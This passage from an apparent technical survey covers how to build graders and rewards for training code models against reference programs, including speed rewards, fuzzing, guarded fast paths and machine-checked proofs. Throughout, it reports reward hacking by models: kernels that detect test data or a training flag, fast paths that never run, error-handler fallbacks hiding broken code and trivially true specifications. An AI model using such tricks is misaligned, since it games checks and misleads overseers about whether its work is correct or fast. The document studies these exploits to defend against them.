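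| Reward only if both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Reward if correct, more if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Separate points for correct and for fast, added up | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results are good evidence that a reward should count speed only after a program agrees with the reference. The two rewards that did this kept correctness about the same as with the new tests and no speed reward. Giving separate points for speed lowered correctness by more than ten percentage points, because fast but wrong programs still received part of the reward. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. When only programs that were both correct and fast were rewarded, its share of correct solutions in the faster half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, and its overall correctness hardly changed.

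Speed was hard to measure. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so small disturbances could change the ranking. When Chambon and colleagues timed programs on the same machines that ran the training, the rank of an unchanged program shifted by 41.2 percentage points on average. They moved the timing to separate machines, which reduced the noise but required more hardware.

A continuous reward, which rewarded correct programs for every small gain in speed, also worked less well than a simple threshold. It produced solutions that were correct and in the faster half 24.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the threshold. Chambon and colleagues think coarser rewards filter out some of the timing noise. However, a threshold gives no credit for improvements that fall short of it, or for further gains once a program has passed it.

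### A reference that the model can run

The model can have some access to the reference. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. It has no internet access and must write a program, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

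In this setting, a model can run its own differential tests and correct its code when the results differ. The four models that Yang, Lieret and colleagues examined in detail spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or inspecting the reference. *SpecFirst* (2026) builds on this by having an agent work out a specification from the reference as a separate step.

The grader uses hidden tests, which another agent created by running the original program on different inputs and recording its printed output, its exit code and the files it created. Some early tests checked too little, for instance only the exit code, and a dummy program that did nothing useful passed an average of 18.5% of the early tests. An automatic check for weak tests reduced this to 3.7%, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. The final 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per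 task, execute an average of 79.7% of the original programs' lines.

In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A reward that required complete agreement with the reference would have been zero for all of these programs, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. For tasks this large, the grader has to give partial credit, such as the share of tests passed.

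Partial credit makes the selection of tests more important. If 300 of 770 tests check the same simple behavior, a program can earn 39% of the reward for that behavior alone. The company Vetto, which made a set of 50 similar tasks called *ProgramBench Vetted*, reports duplicate tests among the faults it found in the original benchmark. Vetto has five models write tests independently and then removes duplicates, which takes more computation and some human review. The company recommends such tasks for training because many small checks can reward progress during a long task.

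ProgramBench doesn't score speed, so a program far slower than the original can pass. To use it for optimization, a grader would have to time the programs as well. The grader could also draw new inputs for each attempt, since the original program can supply the expected outputs.

### Tasks with and without a reference

A reference exists whenever a new program should behave like an old one, as in optimization, refactoring, and porting to another language. Contest problems come with accepted solutions to compare against, and one implementation of a public standard can often serve as the reference for another.

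A new feature usually has no existing program to compare with. Someone can write a reference, but that means solving the task before the model does. If the task is to fix a bug, the old program is wrong on the inputs that matter most. The grader can still use it on other inputs to check that the fix changed nothing else, and test the bug separately. Comparing outputs helps little when the task is to design a user interface or decide what a program should do.

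### Wrong and overly strict references

A bug in the reference causes the grader to penalize correct programs. If the reference is wrong on one in a thousand generated inputs, a correct program has only a 37% chance of passing a thousand tests, while a program with the same bug always passes. Running more tests lowers the correct program's chance further, and training will favor programs that reproduce the bug.

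The obvious fix is to discard tests whose expected answer is doubtful. Fang and colleagues removed the functions that `instcombine` had optimized incorrectly, and they describe such errors as quite common. Chambon and colleagues removed tests on which the human solutions disagreed, though they could not always tell whether the test, the solution or the problem had caused a failure. Cleaning the data left them with 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

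Discarding inputs on which the solutions disagree can also remove useful tests, because solutions may well disagree most often on edge cases. Nor does it catch mistakes that all the solutions share. A grader can look for some of these mistakes by saving inputs on which many otherwise successful attempts disagree with the reference, but a person then has to work out the right answer.

A reference may also be stricter than the task statement. If the task is to list matching files and the reference also sorts them, a correct program that leaves the list unsorted will fail. The environment designer can relax the comparison, at the risk of accepting wrong results, or add the requirement to the statement, which takes work and depends on somebody noticing the problem.

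ProgramBench addresses this by letting the model run the reference to discover such requirements. An audit found no tests of undocumented options in any of the 200 tasks. In five tasks, the output could plausibly depend on implementation details, but none of the tests checked those details. However, the model has to spend part of its effort exploring, and Vetto still lists fairness among the problems it is meant to fix.

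### Programs that fit only the grader's inputs

If the generator draws only numbers below 262,144, the fast path of `div10` returns the correct result on every test. A model can then delete the guard and the general path, still pass all the tests, and gain a little speed. A speed reward therefore favors removing any code that isn't needed to pass the generated tests.

Code can fail on inputs the tests leave out, even without a speed reward. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using more than 900 valid programs from GCC's test suite as a guide. The compiler passes that suite, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepts many invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Accepting invalid programs explained almost all of the difference between its scores of 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the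 hidden ones.

Speed measurements can also be unrepresentative. In the earlier study that *SpecBench* reprints, agents optimized GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In 73.8% of the optimizations, the kernel ran faster when timed alone, but training a complete model with it either failed or was no faster. Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, but some may be real improvements to a kernel that takes up little of the total time. Others work only for a few array sizes.

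To prevent this, the grader can mix inputs from across the full range, inputs near the guards and inputs from real use, and include invalid inputs if the program should reject them. Somebody has to write these generators and decide how the program should treat each kind of input. If one generator is kept out of training, it can be used later to check whether the model's programs work on inputs from a different source. Timing complete applications measures useful speed better but takes longer.

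The grader could also run a fuzzer on each submission to search for a divergence from the reference. In Chambon and colleagues' setup, each training step used about 48 attempts, so a run of 10,000 steps used about 480,000. Ten minutes of fuzzing per attempt would add 80,000 processor-hours, compared with 133 for one more second of ordinary tests. It therefore makes sense to reserve the fuzzer for attempts that have passed the ordinary tests and would earn a high reward. An environment can also require the program to have a certain structure, such as keeping a general path.

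### Tolerances and isolation

If the grader accepts small errors, a speed reward gives the model a reason to make them. Without its guard, the fast path of `div10` gives a wrong quotient for more than 99.9% of 32-bit numbers. But the relative error never exceeds about 4 parts in 100,000, so a grader with a tolerance of 10 parts in 100,000 would accept every answer.

The same problem arises with floating-point numbers. Rounding a number to the 16-bit format changes it by up to about one part in 2,000, compared with one part in 17 million for the 32-bit format. A tolerance of one part in a thousand may therefore let a model switch to the 16-bit format, which is often faster on graphics processors. Zhao and colleagues list changes to precision settings among the exploits that a single edit can introduce.

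The grader can require exact equality for whole numbers. For floating-point results, it can calculate a more precise answer and require that the new program's error against it be at most, say, twice the old program's. The precise calculation is slow. The rule may also reject approximations that users would have welcomed, so the task statement should specify how much accuracy the program may give up.

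If a submission can obtain the reference's answers, matching them doesn't show that its own code is correct. The grader therefore has to isolate the submission from the reference and from any copy of those answers, which requires extra infrastructure and excludes tasks that need open internet access.

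## Requiring a submitted program to keep a general path or supply a proof

A grader that checks only outputs cannot directly locate a program's guard or identify which inputs are risky, and a speed reward encourages the model to delete the general path. An environment could address both problems by making the program's structure part of the task.

### Three functions and three comparisons

Under such a requirement, the model submits a guard, a fast path and a general path as separate functions, and the grader joins them:

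```
bool     guard(uint32_t n);
uint32_t fast(uint32_t n);
uint32_t general(uint32_t n);

uint32_t complete(uint32_t n, bool fast_enabled) {
    if (fast_enabled && guard(n))
        return fast(n);
    return general(n);
}
```

The grader can switch the fast path off by setting `fast_enabled` to false. The grader should supply `complete`, because a program that can read such a switch may behave differently during a check. For example, in *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write GPU kernels, one program checked a flag that the machine-learning library PyTorch sets during training, and used it to bypass its own kernel and inflate the measured speedup.

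The grader then checks that:

1. `general` agrees with the reference on all valid inputs.
2. `fast` agrees with `general` on all valid inputs that satisfy the guard.
3. `complete`, with the fast path on, agrees with the reference on all valid inputs.

If the functions keep no state, the general path always matches the reference, and the fast path matches the general path on every input the guard sends to it, then the complete program also matches the reference. Testing the complete program is still worthwhile because the grader can test only a sample of the inputs in most ranges, and because the functions might interfere with each other, for example if the fast path overwrites a cache that the general path reads.

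Testing the general path separately covers inputs that the fast path would otherwise handle. In `div10`, the line `n / 10` never runs for small numbers, so a mistake affecting only those numbers would stay hidden until someone lowered the guard's limit or switched the fast path off.

Access to the guard also lets the grader find a faulty fast path with less computation. If the guard is "n below 300,000", only one 32-bit number in about 14,300 satisfies it. The grader can call `guard` on random numbers until it has the 236 inputs needed for a 95% chance of exposing the bug. This takes about 3.4 million calls, each of which compares two numbers. Without the guard, the grader would have to run the whole program and the reference 3.4 million times for the same chance.

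Random numbers won't satisfy every guard. If the fast path accepts only files with a particular structure, the grader can ask the model for a generator of such files and use `guard` to confirm that they qualify. The grader should also add its own inputs, since the model's generator may leave out the files that the fast path gets wrong.

### Five submissions

The table shows how five submissions for the division task would fare.

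| Submission | General path against reference | Fast path against general path | Complete program against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fast path, guard "n below 262,144" | passes | passes | passes |
| Same fast path, guard "n below 300,000" | passes | fails | fails if a test hits one of the 3,786 wrong results |
| Stored test answers, empty general path that returns 0 | fails | fails | fails on new inputs |
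| Stored test answers, general path `n / 10` | passes | passes | passes |
| Correct fast path, guard that is never true | passes | has no inputs to compare | passes |

The program that combines stored answers with `n / 10` passes because it is correct. It looks up the right quotient for stored inputs and calculates it for all others, so its output always matches the reference's. Legitimate software does this too. *Iridescent* (2025) describes a framework that samples the calls to a function, finds the most frequent inputs, and adds checks before the general code that return stored results for those inputs. Comparing outputs therefore cannot distinguish the submission from this kind of optimization.

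Only the measured speedup is misleading, and only if the grader times the program on inputs whose answers are already in its table. On new 32-bit numbers, a table of a million answers would help with about one call in 4,300, and the remaining calls would spend time on a failed lookup before dividing. The grader should time programs on new inputs that resemble those expected in use. If real inputs repeat often enough for the table to save time, the program should still be rewarded.

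The guard that is never true gives correct results at the general path's speed. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, saw this while training GPT-5 and named it "ghost optimization". In their example, the program tests a condition that always holds and calls PyTorch's standard function, so the optimized kernel never runs. The reward for a correct program was

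1/(1 + e^−(s − 0.8)),

where s is the speedup over code from PyTorch's own compiler. A program that only matched the compiler earned 0.55 out of 1, and one twice as fast earned 0.77. A model could therefore earn more than half of the maximum without a working optimization.

Tehrani and colleagues responded with a program that follows names through the submitted code and checks whether they lead to a kernel. A kernel in a branch that never runs still passes this check, so their other defense, a code review by GPT-5, has to catch the ghost optimization. *Dr. Kernel* instead observes the program as it runs and marks it incorrect if no custom kernel executes. If the guard is exposed, the grader only has to count how many timing inputs satisfy it.

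The reward can also make an unused fast path worthless. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a correct program's reward equals its speedup, so a copy of the original earns 1. Such a copy earns nothing under the final reward in LLM-VeriOpt.

### Objections to the requirement

No published training experiment appears to have imposed the general-path requirement, so nobody knows how it would change what models learn. The objections below rest on argument and related experiments.

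One model writes both paths, so it may build the same misconception into each, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in separate programs. Comparison with the reference exposes the mistake unless the reference shares it. For a new feature with no reference, the grader can only compare the model's two paths with each other, and agreement between them should earn little reward by itself.

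Many tasks need no fast path. If a model replaces a slow algorithm with a better one that handles every input, keeping the old algorithm adds code without making the program safer. The environment can accept a general path alone and require a guard only when the program treats some inputs separately. Such guards are ordinary engineering practice. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes compilers that copy a loop and put a run-time test in front, so that the fast copy can omit checks.

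The structure also helps with code written for particular array sizes. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for data with 64 channels that ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because the fixed number let the compiler unroll a loop completely. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a legitimate optimization, so it tested kernels on different values but never on different sizes. If such a kernel came with a guard that checks for 64 channels and a general path for other inputs, the grader could test other sizes without penalizing the specialization.

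At least one training run has discouraged fallbacks. In *Kevin* (2025), a model received credit for a correct answer after wrapping a faulty kernel in an error handler that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. The environment now gives a score of zero to any program that contains `try` or `except`. Requiring a general path would allow the fallback but still expose the faulty kernel, provided the grader runs `fast` without access to PyTorch or the general path.

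The full set of checks takes longer than comparing only the complete program with the reference, which requires one run of each per input. It adds a run of the general path and, where the guard holds, a run of the fast path. If the general path is as slow as the reference and the fast path takes almost no time, the total time grows by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. If the general path is the unchanged reference, the grader can skip comparing the two.

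Caching saves some of this time. Tehrani and colleagues stored the results for each program and removed differences in comments and formatting before looking for a match. This raised the share of programs with a stored result to about 16% over three weeks and saved 227.6 hours of evaluation. The comparisons also don't need quiet machines, as timing does. When a remote test keeps failing to give a definite result, Chambon and colleagues may rerun it locally to check correctness, but they don't use the local timing to reward speed.

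A more serious objection is that a model may formally meet the requirement and still submit an incorrect program. GPT-5.5 was asked for a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel checked whether the input had the same size as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed because the test data contained no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374 times. Such a kernel has a guard and could also have a correct general path for other sizes, but its incorrect fast path would still pass every comparison on that data. Zhang and colleagues exposed the error by also testing negated inputs, so the requirement does not remove the need for a good generator of test inputs.

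A language model can review the code for tricks like this, but not always reliably. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review 453 kernels that passed the stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, but two of those were legitimate specializations. Another of the six computes the running product along a row and stops once it reaches zero, leaving zeros for the rest.

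Stopping when a row's product reaches zero is wrong if an infinity comes later in the row, because zero times infinity is "not a number". GPT-5.5 identified this error. Claude Sonnet incorrectly flagged a different one, that the kernel would leave wrong zeros in rows whose product never reaches zero, but the code stops only at zero. Comparing the fast and general paths on a row that contains a zero followed by an infinity would expose the real error without a reviewer.

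### Rewarding a model for writing the test

An environment can also require the model to write the differential test, meaning a generator and a rule for comparing results. The grader can score the test by mutation testing.

The test must also accept the correct program, because otherwise a test that rejected everything would get full marks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) states both conditions for an input x with expected output y:

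reference(x) = y and buggy(x) ≠ reference(x).

A simple reward for a whole test is

r = v × k/m,

where v is 1 if the test accepts the correct program and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of faults it catches out of m. Four of the six mutants of `div10` shown earlier give wrong results, so m is 4. A test that draws a thousand uniform 32-bit numbers reliably catches only the mutant without a guard and earns about 0.25. A test that tries the twenty numbers around the guard catches all four and earns 1.

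Researchers have trained models with similar rewards, though for ordinary tests. In *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), a model plans tests for hardware designs and gets credit for the faults its tests catch only if the correct design passes them. *ExecCritic* (2026) has a model write a test for a reported bug. The reward is zero unless the test fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. For tests that meet this condition, the reward rises with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct repairs the test accepts and the share of incorrect repairs it rejects.

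Using other attempts at the repair, as *ExecCritic* does, has two advantages over planting faults in one program. A model's own mistakes are often subtler than a changed constant, and several correct repairs help to expose a test that is too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that passing on a reference means little if the reference is wrong or the test depends on incidental behavior, such as row order.

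Rewarding a model for catching faults does not guarantee that it will write much better tests. In *Ockhamareto* (2026), a small Qwen model's tests caught 14.5% of the planted faults before training. Training it with ordinary GRPO, which used the whole test suite's score as the reward, raised this only to 18.9% and lengthened the average suite from 2.53 to 3.43 tests. A method that assigned credit to separate segments of the output reached 49.9% with an average of 2.60 tests.

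In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, which involved no model training, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had agents port 40 programs from ProgramBench to Lean and write differential tests comparing each port with the original. Of 36 planted faults, the agents' tests caught 28 and ProgramBench's hidden tests caught 17. In a larger set of 190 faults, the agents' tests caught only 53%.

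Even so, telling the agents which faults their tests had missed improved the ports. The finished ports passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, about ten percentage points more than when the agents did not get that information.

### Proving that the fast path is correct

A stricter environment could require a machine-checked proof that the submitted program equals the reference on every valid input. If the general path is the reference itself, the model only has to prove that

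if guard(n) is true, then fast(n) = reference(n), for every valid n.

As Ye and colleagues point out, this is enough to prove the complete program correct, because it runs the reference on all other inputs.

The proof for `div10` is short. When n is below 262,144, the fast path's result before rounding exceeds n/10 by less than one tenth, which is too little to reach the next whole number.

Ye and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 189 small functions written in Lean and asked for faster versions with proofs that they were equal to the originals. It succeeded on 156, or 83%, including 21 that needed a second attempt. The median speedup was only 1.12 times, counting functions without an improvement as unchanged, though 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The three largest gains came from using a formula in place of a loop that adds up numbers.

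In 17 of the ported applications, the agents proved 92 rewrites. One added a fast path to a function for powers of ten, which returns immediately when the exponent is zero. It made the function 9.29 times as fast on a benchmark that included that exponent. Whole applications gained less, running faster in 47 of 51 scenarios with an average speedup of 1.12 times. They still ran at about 15% of the speed of the original C, C++, Go and Rust programs. The proofs compare each rewrite with the Lean port, so they don't cover mistakes made in porting.

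The grader must set the statement the model must prove. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model received a reward when a verifier accepted its specification of a program, and it learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. Ye and colleagues, like Trivet, therefore keep the reference unchanged and allow only Lean's standard axioms. They also forbid Lean's options for running code other than the code in the proof, since a model could otherwise prove a slow function correct and have the grader time a different, incorrect one.

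A program that comes with a proof still needs its speed measured on new inputs. The program with stored answers and the one with a guard that is never true both match the reference's output on every input, so a model could prove either correct.

### What the proofs cost

Ye and colleagues don't report how many tokens their proofs used or how much they cost. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) do so for a harder task in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs programs called smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Agents had to prove in Lean that a contract's compiled code refines a readable specification of what the contract should do.

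The agents completed proofs for all 35 contracts that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou tried, which total 11,146 lines of source code. Detailed measurements cover the nine hardest, which took GPT-6 Astra between 6 and 35 hours each. Four of these are shown below.

| Contract | Human prompts | Output tokens | Time to write the proof | Time for Lean to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 2 | 0.5 million | 6 h 9 min | 4 min |
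| Morpho Blue | 1 | 1.4 million | 14 h 11 min | 16 min |
| UniswapV3Pool | 1 | 3.7 million | 30 h 17 min | 46 min |
| MetaMorpho | 5 | 3.7 million | 34 h 30 min | 15 min |

The whole evaluation ran within one month on two subscriptions at $200 each. Those are flat fees, so they do not show what the computation cost OpenAI. After small changes to the source of one contract, repairs to its proof took less than two hours each, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Switching to a different compiler mode took another 11 hours.

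Before attempting a proof, the agents ran differential tests comparing the compiled code with the specification. They used between 1,325 and 4,025 random cases for the seven contracts with records of this stage. The tests and a later review exposed errors in the specifications. The review also found a known compiler bug, missed by the random tests, in two contracts.

Some of the original theorems were false in extreme cases. For one contract, the compiled code failed where the specification succeeded, but only when given more gas (the payment for computation) than any transaction could supply. The agent reported this after 21 hours, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou added a limit on gas to the theorem. Four of the nine theorems have conditions of this kind. In training, nobody would be available to approve such a change. If the model could add conditions itself, it might exclude the inputs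 on which its program is wrong. If it couldn't, even a good program would get no reward when the original theorem was false in an extreme case.

Proofs of this size take too long to require for every training attempt. The nine took an average of 21 hours each, so a run with 480,000 attempts would need about ten million hours. Proofs of small functions are more realistic, but Trivet's loop-free proofs cost an average of $1.47 each, so the same run would still cost about $700,000. Like long fuzzing runs, proofs are better reserved for attempts that have passed the tests and would earn a high reward.
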